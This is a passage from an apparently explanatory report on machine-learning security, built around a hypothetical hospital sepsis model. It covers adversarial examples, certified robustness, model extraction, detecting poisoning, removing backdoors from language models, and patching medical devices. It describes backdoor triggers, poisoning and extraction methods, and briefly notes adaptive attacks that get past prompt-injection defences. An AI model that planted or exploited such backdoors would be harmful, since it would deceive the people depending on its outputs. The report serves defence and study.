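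| Images and permitted change | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 of 255 steps per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 steps per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

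On ImageNet, the defended model therefore loses 12.2 percentage points even when nobody attacks it. Part of this gap arises because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Bunzel compared all the defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the category. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking may not reflect what developers can achieve now.

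Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an ordinary ImageNet model is wrong about every attacked image, and that attackers manipulate a share $q$ of all images. The defended model gives more correct answers overall only if

$$78.80(1-q)+62.12\,q>91.0(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 16%. Hardly any hospital will see one manipulated reading in six. It might still choose the defended model, because an error that an attacker picks can be much more harmful than an average one, but honest patients would pay for the protection with additional wrong scores. The exact loss for patient readings could be quite different from the loss for photographs.

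### Why published defences failed

Many defences stopped a particular attack without removing the weakness. Suppose engineers round every reading to a whole number before it reaches the model. A tiny change then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the gradient-sign step has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model would appear almost perfectly robust in a test, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the model's gradient without it and then push selected readings just past the rounding threshold, or use random search.

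To make such mistakes less likely, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes Square Attack's random search. AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robustness figures that the defences' developers had published. In its creators' tests of more than 50 defended models, the published figures were often more than ten percentage points too high, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack may exist. Developers can also gradually tune their defences to the known set. RobustBench therefore also invites attacks designed for one particular defence. Attackers can always adapt to a defence, because the developer has to publish or install it before they study it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also got past language models' defences against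 prompt injection.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size, including those nobody has invented yet. As in the defence against hidden triggers, the serving program adds random noise to many copies of a patient's readings, here with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reading. The model's most frequent decision wins. If the model gives this decision with probability $p>1/2$, no change shorter than

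$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$.

The formula is easiest to understand if the boundary between "alarm" and "no alarm" is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the patient's readings. The noise then leaves the readings on the same side with probability $p=\Phi(d/\sigma)$, so $d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A flat boundary is provably the worst case, because with the same $p$, no other shape of boundary would let an attack succeed with a smaller change to the readings.

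With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.64. An attacker who changes 1,000 readings by 0.02 each moves the input by $0.02\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.63$, just within the radius. But the patient from the linear example, whose probability of 73% was barely above the alarm threshold of 70%, would have a $p$ of only about 0.54 and a radius of 0.05. The guarantee is weakest for patients with ambiguous readings, and adding more noise does not solve this because it also hides real differences between patients.

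The program also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. At 99.9% confidence, it can guarantee a radius of at most $1.5\sigma$ from 100 copies, even if they all agree. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to $3.8\sigma$. *RRISE* (2026) cites earlier work that used up to 100,000 copies per image and took more than 1,500 hours on graphics processors for 50,000 images. With 100,000 copies for each of 800 beds, the hospital would have to calculate 80 million scores every five minutes.

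Newer methods replace most of these copies with a calculation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that its method guarantees a correct answer for 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images under changes whose absolute values add up to at most 3, against 29.2% for the best older method in the comparison. However, the new method relies on more assumptions than the older one. It treats the model as linear near each input, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that this assumption can fail in exactly the directions an attacker uses.

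*Position* (2025) argues that guarantees of this kind are not enough to make a model secure. They ensure only that the decision stays the same when the input changes within a given radius. The original decision may already be wrong, and an attacker who swaps two patients' sensors changes the input by far more than any practical radius covers.

### Formal verification and network size

A verification program tries to prove that no permitted change to an input leads to a forbidden output. For the linear model, this takes only a short calculation. The attack can move a total of 1 to anywhere between −1 and 3, so the program cannot prove that the alarm will sound. In many neural networks, each neuron passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero. If the permitted changes keep the value between 2 and 3, the neuron always passes it on. If the value can lie anywhere between −1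 and 2, the program may have to examine both cases. Thirty such neurons give about a billion combinations, though good programs can rule out large groups of them at once.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual comparison of programs that verify neural networks. Thirteen programs took part in July 2026. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which was developed mainly at American universities. The time limits for each set of tasks added up to at most six hours, which allows an average of about 3.6 minutes per task in a set of 100.

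The networks in the competition ranged from small ones for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with about 300 neurons each, to VGG16, an image network with about 138 million parameters. VGG16's inclusion doesn't mean the programs can prove much about it. Size is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a proof about changes to a few pixels leaves most neurons fixed as active or inactive, even in a large network. The largest language model in the 250-document experiment had almost 100 times as many parameters as VGG16, and the competition provides no evidence that anyone could verify such a model.

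Even a proof may not exactly match the program that runs on the ward. Verification programs commonly reason about exact numbers, while computers round them, so two programs can classify an input very close to the boundary differently. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for such cases in 2026, but acknowledge that an input's classification can still depend on details of the computation. Because a false proof is worse than none, the competition's organisers also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a correct one.

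### Do real attackers calculate gradients?

Apruzzese and other researchers from universities and industry titled their 2022 paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not find a single attacker who had used gradients to deceive a model in the real world. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still holds this view for network intrusion detectors. An outsider does not know the detector's parameters and usually cannot send it test queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so changing one freely may break the connection. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model take less effort than computing gradients.

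Collections of supposedly real attacks are weaker evidence of a practical threat than their length suggests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the examples in a MITRE catalogue. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. In a hospital, for instance, an attacker could move an electrode in a few seconds instead of computing an adversarial example.

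Other researchers answer that software can do the mathematics. According to *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), which deals with malicious Windows programs, automatic search methods can produce adversarial examples in large numbers, even for models that have no usable gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which examines transfer attacks on a detector in commercial use, accepts that real attackers may not use gradients but suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best one. This is less efficient than a search that uses the gradient.

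The sceptics have the better evidence about what attackers have done so far. That evidence is mostly a lack of known cases, however, and a company that finds a misclassified malicious file often cannot tell how its author chose the changes. The tests on cars and drones give the other side a stronger argument about what attackers could do next. The designer of a poster has to do the calculation only once, and thousands of people could then print the same file. As with software exploits, a finished tool in circulation spares other attackers the initial work. No measurement from 2026 shows that criminals have begun to use such tools against models, so a hospital with a limited budget should first protect itself against swapped sensors and falsified readings.

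### Queries that reveal records or copy the model

Attackers can also use a model's answers to learn about its training data. Membership inference is possible because models often give more confident answers for examples they have seen in training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can measure this difference:

1. The attacker collects similar data and trains many imitations of the target, known as shadow models, some with the person's record and some without it.
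2. The attacker notes the scores that both groups give for this record.
3. The attacker sends the record to the real model and checks which group its score resembles more.

Suppose the models trained with the record give it a score of about 0.95, and those trained without it give about 0.80. If the hospital's model returns 0.94, the record was probably in the training table.

The attack works less well on large language models, because they are trained on each text only a few times among an enormous number of others. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, applied one of the strongest versions to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen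 other text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A few records can still be much easier to identify than this average suggests. The sepsis model may also reveal more than a language model, since its table is far smaller and the training program goes through it many times.

Model extraction uses queries to build a copy. For the simple linear model, with a constant $b$ added to the total, the attacker can convert every returned probability $s$ back into

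$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=w\cdot x+b.$$

If the attacker sets all readings to zero, the answer reveals $b$. Setting one reading to 1 and the rest to zero then reveals that reading's weight. After 1,001 queries, the attacker has the complete model. At ten queries a second, this takes less than two minutes.

If the service returned only "alarm" or "no alarm", the attacker could find a reading at which the answer changes by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten queries locate one such point to within about a thousandth of the original interval, so roughly 10,000 queries would reproduce nearly all the alarm decisions. A neural network can't be reconstructed this simply, so the attacker has to train an imitation on a large number of queries and answers, and the copy will only be approximate. The attacker may still be able to use it to calculate gradients and prepare adversarial examples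 that transfer to the hospital's model, without querying the service again.

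## Detecting an attack and repairing a trained model

Copying the hospital's model takes thousands of queries, and falsifying diagnoses requires changing records. Both attacks leave traces in the logs, but staff have to find them among millions of ordinary entries.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose that the cluster takes in 10 million records a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector finds 95% of the malicious records and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

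| Records | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+10{,}000}\approx 0.94\%,$$

or fewer than 1 in 100. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the hospital needs about 105 people working eight-hour shifts. A detector that found every malicious record would only raise the share to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but for half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless record in 105,000.

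Real figures can be worse. At one large security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks around the clock, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, according to measurements cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Analysts faced with so many irrelevant alerts start to suppress whole classes of them or read only those the software rates as severe, and a skilled attacker can hide among the alerts they ignore.

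### Combining signals and ranking alarms

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and errs independently, about 90 malicious and 10 harmless records will set off both detectors, so 90% of the joint alarms are real. Full independence is an optimistic assumption, since a patient with a rare disease may look suspicious to both. If 5% of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, there are 500 joint false alarms, and only 15% of the joint alarms are real. Requiring both alarms also increases the number of missed malicious records from five to ten.

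The hospital can also rank alerts and check as many as its staff can manage, starting with the highest-ranked. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that scores each alert by its severity, the number of alerts around it, how many different kinds those include, how rare its own kind is, and whether it recurs at regular intervals. Across eight collections of alerts, the combined score ranked a random true alert above a random false one with an average probability of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

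The collection with the smallest share of true alerts had 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the 44, while ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. Analysts who read only the top tenth of the ranking would still read roughly 20 false alerts for each true one, but they would have a tenth of the work and miss only one attack alert.

These alerts concerned intrusions into computers and networks, not falsified patient records, and only one of the eight collections came from a real company's network. The best version also uses alerts from before and after each event, which delays the ranking by half an hour or more. An attacker who knows the method can leave long gaps between steps, although Uetz and colleagues point out that a single step often sets off several kinds of alert at once.

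Grouping alarms by user account could help detect falsified records. If 2,000 accounts produce the 10,000 false alarms, each has five on average. An additional 95 alarms would stand out if they came from one account, but not if they were spread over 95 stolen accounts.

### Attack or ordinary change?

A model's input data also change without an attacker. In a flu epidemic, more patients have a fever, and a new laboratory device may give slightly higher lactate values than the old one. Such distribution shift can produce the same numbers as an attack, so a statistical test can detect the change but not its cause.

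Operators usually watch the distribution of each input, the share of missing values, the distribution of the scores and the number of alarms. They also compare scores with later diagnoses, although those arrive days or weeks late and may themselves be false. A common measure for inputs is the population stability index. The operator sorts values into groups and compares each group's share in the training data, $p_i$, with its share now, $q_i$:

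$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

By a common rule of thumb, index values below 0.1 count as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change. If the share of patients with high lactate rises from 30% to 45%, and the operator uses only the groups "high" and "normal", the index is 0.097, so this considerable change would still count as stable.

Comparing each month's data only with the previous month's can miss a slow attack. Suppose an attacker lowers the recorded lactate of sepsis patients by one further percentage point each month, so that the model gradually stops treating high lactate as a warning. After two years, the recorded values are 24% too low, but no monthly comparison has shown more than a tiny change.

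A cumulative sum can catch this because it adds up small deviations:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+x_t-k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the percentage by which this month's average lies below the reference, and $k$ is the deviation that the operator tolerates. With a fixed reference from before the attack, $x_t$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 each month. If $k=2$ and the operator investigates when the sum reaches 10, the warning comes in the sixth month. If the operator replaces the reference each month with the previous month's data, $x_t$ stays at about 1 and the sum stays at zero. The hospital should therefore keep an old reference as well as a recent one, even though legitimate changes in the data will also trigger warnings when compared with the old one.

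None of these averages reveals a small, targeted attack. The 29 false records that could silence the alarm for one chosen patient would barely change any of them, whether the records arrived in one night or over a month.

Staff need other evidence to find the cause of a change in a statistic. A flu epidemic should also raise temperatures and admissions, and a new device should change results only at its own site, starting on the day it was installed. If lactate falls but the same patients' blood pressure and breathing do not change, the laboratory can retest stored blood samples and compare the device's memory with the database. A mismatch would show that the value changed after the measurement, though a software error could have caused this instead of an attack. Cinà and colleagues suggest varying when and where an organisation collects training data. This makes poisoning harder and should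 also give investigators more independent sources to compare.

### Why a model is harder to patch

An engineer can repair a faulty conversion program by correcting one line of code, but a manipulated model has no faulty line. False records shift many weights slightly, and the same weights also help to produce correct scores for other patients. The engineers can replace all the weights or try to adjust them, and each option depends on records that they must have kept before the attack:

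| Repair | What must exist | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | Dated model files with signed hashes, matching code and packages | Minutes of work, but an older model |
| Find the false records | Data snapshots, provenance records, change logs | Days or weeks of investigation |
| Retrain | The corrected table, the training program and its settings | A complete training run and new tests |
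| Fine-tune | Several thousand records known to be clean | A small part of a training run |
| Unlearn | The false records, or examples like them | Minutes to hours, then thorough tests |

Returning to an earlier model is the quickest repair, and it requires little storage. Two years of monthly versions of a 500-megabyte model fit into 12 gigabytes. However, the hospital must know when the attack began. If it began eight months ago, last month's model is also poisoned, and a clean model from nine months ago may not handle the units or test names that the laboratories use now.

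### Finding the false records and retraining

Investigators can start from a wrong score and look for the training records that contributed to it. Influence functions, on which *Delta-Influence* (2024) builds, estimate how the score would change if a given record had less weight in training. Ranking the records by these estimates can put the most suspicious ones first, but someone still has to check them against the original measurements.

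Retraining from scratch removes the effect of every record that the engineers delete, so it is the usual standard for judging other methods. It fails if the engineers miss too many poisoned records. Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, planted a trigger in 1% of a set of training images, deleted some of the poisoned images and retrained. The backdoor kept working until they had deleted at least 80% of the poisoned images. On scans of lymph nodes, retraining also performed poorly until they had found most of the poisoned scans.

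The earlier example of 160 sepsis cases among 200 similar patients shows how such a threshold can arise. If an attacker adds 100 false records and the hospital finds and removes 70, the remaining 30 still lower the score to 160/230, or 0.696. This is just below the alarm threshold of 0.7, so the alarm does not sound.

Retraining the sepsis model may take only hours, but retraining a large language model can be prohibitively expensive. The division into 101 separately trained models, described earlier as a defence, also reduces the retraining needed for a repair. If the false records belong to one patient, the engineers need to retrain only one model. If the records belong to 100 patients in random tables, the engineers need to retrain about 64 models, which removes most of this benefit.

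### Further training on clean records

Fine-tuning on clean data works quite well against general damage. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested it and seven other repair methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method every poisoned record and up to 10% of the original training's computation, both generous allowances. One attack with 1,250 altered images had reduced a model's accuracy to 69.6%. Fine-tuning on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining from scratch.

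The same method usually failed against attacks on chosen cases. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that poison moves the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, and their experiments with simple linear models support this. The explanation is intuitive for a backdoor, because clean records lack the trigger and so produce no error for the training program to correct.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a similar result for language models. They planted backdoors and then trained the models for 20 steps on about 84 million tokens of ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model whose results they describe in detail, the backdoors worked as before. Souly and colleagues did see backdoors weaken, but over at least 1,700 steps. A hospital should therefore not assume that a short course of clean training has repaired a model.

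### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Researchers developed it mainly for people who want a company to delete their data. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the training step for the set $B$ of bad records:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

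Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the bad records, whereas training lowers it on every record. If the step size $\alpha$ is too large or the engineers repeat the step too often, the model also loses what it learned from the good records. In the test with the altered images, gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

None of the eight methods in that test matched retraining across the different attacks. Success also depended on the model, as gradient ascent helped against targeted poison in an image model but not in a language model. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the poisoning.

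Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that membership inference tests, the usual check, can mislead. These tests suggested that most methods had removed the records, but a more sensitive test with specially marked records still found traces in the model. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) therefore treats poisoning as a particularly informative test of unlearning, because it measures whether the harmful behaviour is gone.

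The experiments used fairly small models, and later work has reduced some of the drawbacks. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes gradient ascent for models that summarise texts. Unlearning about 1,000 detected records took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. The program checked the summaries every ten steps and restored the previous version of the model if their quality fell below 95% of the original. This protects ordinary performance, but a model can pass the check and still contain the backdoor.

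Some repair methods work even when only part of the poisoned data has been identified. Goel and colleagues tested one that weakens the weights most closely tied to the bad records, and found that it removed a trigger with just 10% of the poisoned images identified. However, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points on two standard image sets, and it failed completely when the attacker had swapped the labels of two classes. A trigger seems to depend on a few unusually important weights, while swapped labels affect many. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, reducing its average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

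*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the situation of a hospital that has downloaded a model but doesn't have its training data. Engineers make a small set of similarly corrupted examples and train a copy of the model on them, which strengthens the unwanted behaviour. They then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. This almost eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the engineers must know roughly what kind of corruption to imitate.

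*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit deletion by planting a weak signal and later requesting the removal of selected harmless records. Removing those records makes the signal strong enough to work. A hospital that lets patients withdraw their data should therefore retest its model after each round of deletions.

### Removing known and unknown backdoors

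Engineers who know a trigger can target it directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a language model's internal numbers with and without the trigger to find the direction $v$, a list of numbers of length 1, in which it moves them. In its basic form, weight orthogonalisation then replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W'=(I-vv^{\top})W,$$

so that this part of the model can no longer produce anything in that direction. The method also protects the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. It needs neither the poisoned data nor further training, and on average it left fewer working backdoors than the other defences in the comparison. Attacks that made the model insert malicious code succeeded in 0% of cases afterwards.

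Unknown triggers are harder to remove. Bouger and colleagues worked with six language models and eight kinds of backdoor, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. This often suppressed other backdoors too. In one model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. They propose that developers plant a harmless backdoor and remove it later, in the hope that an attacker's backdoor disappears with it.

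The researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, but those that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose that kind, so the defence is more useful as an additional measure than as a guarantee. A backdoor's location can also make it harder to remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers. Two removal methods did not reliably eliminate it because they changed other parts of the model.

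Retraining on a corrected table therefore seems the best permanent repair for the sepsis model, and the hospital can use an earlier model until the retrained one is ready. Unlearning makes more sense for a large downloaded model that the hospital can't retrain, though replacing that model may be even safer.

### An incident from first sign to restored service

Suppose that the hospital network retrains its model on the first day of each month. In early May, the following happens:

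1. **Day 1, morning.** A doctor reports two patients whose sepsis set off no alarm. The serving log contains their readings, their scores of 0.44 and 0.51, and the hash of the model that calculated them.
2. **Day 1, midday.** The hospital replaces the model's alarms with a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing and temperature. The engineers stop all retraining and copy the logs, model files and data snapshots to storage that the cluster cannot change.
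3. **Day 1, afternoon.** The model's hash matches the one the engineers signed after training, so nobody has swapped the file. The hashes of all 300 packages match the recorded list. The monitors' own memories agree with the logged readings, which makes tampering between the bedside and the model unlikely.
4. **Day 2, morning.** The engineers run the saved readings through older models. April's model gives 0.83 and 0.80, so something probably went wrong in May's retraining. They compare the two training tables and find 30,000 new rows, as expected, but also 140 old rows with changed diagnoses.
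5. **Day 2, afternoon.** The change log links 112 of those changes to one doctor's account, all at night. The login log shows that someone first used the account from an unfamiliar address on 11 April. The hospital blocks the account and replaces its password.
6. **Day 3.** A search for the same address reveals nine false new rows from a second account. Staff compare other recent records of similar patients with signed laboratory results and the doctors' original notes, in case the intruder also used an address they don't know about.
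7. **Day 4.** April's model returns to service. Its signed hash is correct, its training table dates from before the first suspicious login, and it performs well on recent patients with confirmed diagnoses.
8. **Days 5 to 14.** The engineers restore the old diagnoses from April's snapshot, delete the nine false rows and retrain. They test the new model on patients it has not seen, including the two missed cases, and run it alongside April's model without sending alarms. It goes into service once the hospital has any approval it needs.

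The investigation would have failed at several points without the right records. If the serving log had stored only scores, the engineers could not have repeated the calculation with April's model. If each training run had overwritten the previous table, they would have had nothing to compare. An intruder with write access to the change log could have deleted the 112 entries, so the log should go to a separate machine immediately. If the fault had been in the downloaded notes model, comparing the tables would have found nothing, and the engineers would have had to test that model separately.

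### What organisations do in practice

The best-known interview study on the subject, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), is now dated. It covered 28 organisations, most of which had no suitable tools to protect their models. The paper gives the number as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another, where it leaves out three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Poisoning was the attack that worried them most, with ten votes, while adversarial examples received two.

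Ten of the 28 organisations worked in cybersecurity and five in healthcare, so these organisations probably knew more about security than the average user of machine learning. Even so, many security analysts assumed that well-known libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were inherently safe against manipulated data and inputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues also described questions that incident responders could not answer, such as which files to examine after an attack, how to isolate a model from systems that use its output, and how to prove that a repaired model no longer has the old weakness.

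They called for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning. MITRE now maintains one called ATLAS, which contains the entry on the ShadowRay campaign. ATLAS can help a hospital decide which events to log and which attacks to rehearse, but it doesn't measure how common each attack is.

More recent evidence is about sorting alerts rather than repairing models. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies published between 2015 and 2026, only a few of which had tested their methods in working operations centres. Some centres report large improvements from ranking alerts. Uetz and colleagues cite one where the share of true alerts rose from about 7% to 33%. Such reports come from organisations that chose to publish a success, and they don't show whether a typical hospital could identify a poisoned model or still has last month's training table.

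## Why safety-critical systems are harder to secure

Safety-critical systems are those whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, and many of them have to keep running during both an attack and the repair. A ventilator in use cannot stop for a patch, and neither can an aircraft in flight. In the invented sepsis incident, by contrast, the hospital network could switch its model off on the first day because a simple rule took over the alarms and nurses could still examine their patients.

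### Patching a ward that never closes

Safety-critical systems take longer to patch than office computers, partly because a faulty patch could harm someone rather than just interrupt a morning's work. Before a hospital patches a bedside monitor, someone has to show that the new version still measures correctly and sounds its alarms, and staff have to find a time when no patient is connected to it. Suppose a hospital network has 800 monitors to patch and 20 spares to use in their place. If it can patch and check 20 devices a day, the work will take 40 days. A chemical plant may take longer, because many plants shut down for maintenance only once every few years.

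*ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026) warns that such delays become more dangerous as AI speeds up attacks. Many organisations have a board that approves every change to important systems, but an automated attack may leave only a few minutes to respond, which is too little time for the board to meet. Operators of critical services may therefore have to let software install patches without human approval, although ENISA also expects more frequent patches to cause more outages. One company told the agency that its CVE count had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to almost 500 in the same quarter of 2026.

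For most flaws, delaying a patch is less dangerous than ENISA suggests when it describes the choice as one between a possible outage and a nearly certain AI-driven break-in. Suppose that a rushed patch has a 1% chance of stopping the alarms on a hospital ward. Attackers eventually exploit perhaps 2% of published vulnerabilities, and if 1% of those are used against this hospital, an average flaw has a 0.02% chance of leading to an attack there. Rushing the patch is then worthwhile only if the attack would do more than 50 times as much harm as the outage. But if criminals are already using the flaw against services like the hospital's, the chance of an attack may be 10%, and waiting is hard to justify.

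Regulators cause less of the delay in patching medical devices than one might expect, because the FDA typically does not need to review a routine security patch before its release. The manufacturer still has to test the patch, and the hospital has to install it.

### The exposure window

The best-known repair deadline for medical devices comes from guidance the FDA issued in 2016. If a security flaw poses an unacceptable risk to patients, the manufacturer should tell its customers about the flaw and interim protective measures within 30 days, and distribute a tested fix within 60. These deadlines are not binding, but a manufacturer that meets them, shares information about threats and knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw can expect the FDA not to enforce certain reporting duties.

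If the manufacturer takes the full 60 days and attackers need the BSI's most recent average of 8, the device is open to attack for 60 − 8 = 52 days. Even the interim measures may come 22 days too late. The average exposure cannot be shorter than 52 days if the average time to exploit, $T$, is 8, because a flaw that attackers first use after the repair counts as zero days of exposure and not as a negative number:

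$$E[\max(0,\,60-T)]\ \ge\ 60-E[T]=52.$$

For example, if attackers exploit nine out of ten flaws after 1 day and the tenth after 71 days, they take 8 days on average, but the average exposure is 53 days. A hospital that then takes another 40 days to patch its monitors leaves the last of them vulnerable for much longer.

This calculation applies only to the small share of flaws that attackers exploit. The BSI's average covers all kinds of software, and criminals may well attack web servers sooner than infusion pumps.

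The 60 days begin when the manufacturer learns of the flaw, while the 8 days begin only when the flaw becomes public. If a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it 45 days later, the fix arrives 15 days after publication and the window shrinks to 7 days. Private reporting may therefore protect patients more than faster testing would. ENISA cites a warning from the Dutch cyber agency that AI agents remove this advantage, because an attacker's agent can find the same flaw and turn it into an exploit before anyone publishes it.

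### Equipment that outlives its support

Hospitals use some scanners for more than ten years, and grid operators may keep a controller for thirty. If a hospital replaces 80 of its 800 bedside monitors a year, a security feature that becomes standard in 2026 will not be on all of them until 2036. Older devices may lack the memory for modern encryption, or their manufacturers may have gone out of business.

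The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a flaw is likely to become easier to exploit over a device's life. Once support ends, the manufacturer may be unable to supply patches, and the risk passes to the hospital, which usually has neither the source code nor the right to change it. ENISA considers that old systems can still be defended, and recommends separating them from other networks, monitoring them and replacing them in stages.

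Learned models also gradually lose accuracy unless they are retrained. A manufacturer that freezes its model to avoid new approvals has to accept this loss, but regular retraining gives attackers repeated chances to poison the model.

### When the lock is the danger

Office software commonly locks an account for 15 minutes after several wrong passwords. On an infusion pump, the same rule could prevent a nurse from changing a dose in an emergency. An attacker could also lock out the whole ward by entering wrong passwords for every account.

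IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, prohibits locking accounts that operators need for essential functions, even temporarily. Hospitals make a similar exception for patient records by letting staff bypass the normal access rules in an emergency and logging who did so. This helps patients, but a thief with a stolen login can use the emergency access too, and the hospital may not notice until someone reads the log.

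Security software that automatically disconnects an infected machine causes the same conflict. It is useful on a laptop, but on a networked patient monitor it may cut the connection that carries alarms to the nurses' station. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA recommends that a protective measure not create a greater safety risk than the flaw it addresses.

### Why a good safety record does not cover attacks

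Engineers often support a safety claim with a long period without failures. If a system fails in each independent trial with probability $p$, it survives $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with no failures, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

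For large passenger aircraft, regulators accept a catastrophic failure only if engineers expect it to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to fly that many hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish such rates by testing.

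Less demanding targets are difficult too. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers in the United States. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever developers change the software. If the hospital retrains its model every month, even a month without failures rules out only rates above about three failures a month.

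Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on specifications, design reviews and redundant parts. A learned model has no complete specification to review.

The 3/n rule also holds only if the trials resemble later use, and an attacker can violate that condition. If $F$ is the set of inputs on which the model fails, the failure rate in normal operation is the probability that a patient's readings are in $F$. An attacker who knows one input in $F$ and can produce it can make the model fail every time, however rare that input is in normal operation. For example, a billion tests on ordinary patient readings could miss the backdoor triggered by a temperature of 37.003 degrees.

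Redundancy calculations fail for a similar reason. If two sensors fail independently, each about once in a thousand hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. But if the sensors share software, an attacker with one exploit for it can disable both at once. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse such attacks separately, and gives the example of all a hospital's bedside monitors restarting together when there are too few staff to watch every patient.

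The agency also states that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past data. It wants manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw and to assess security separately from ordinary safety. Testers might leave a defect alone because it almost never occurs, but it may need repair if an attacker can trigger it at will.

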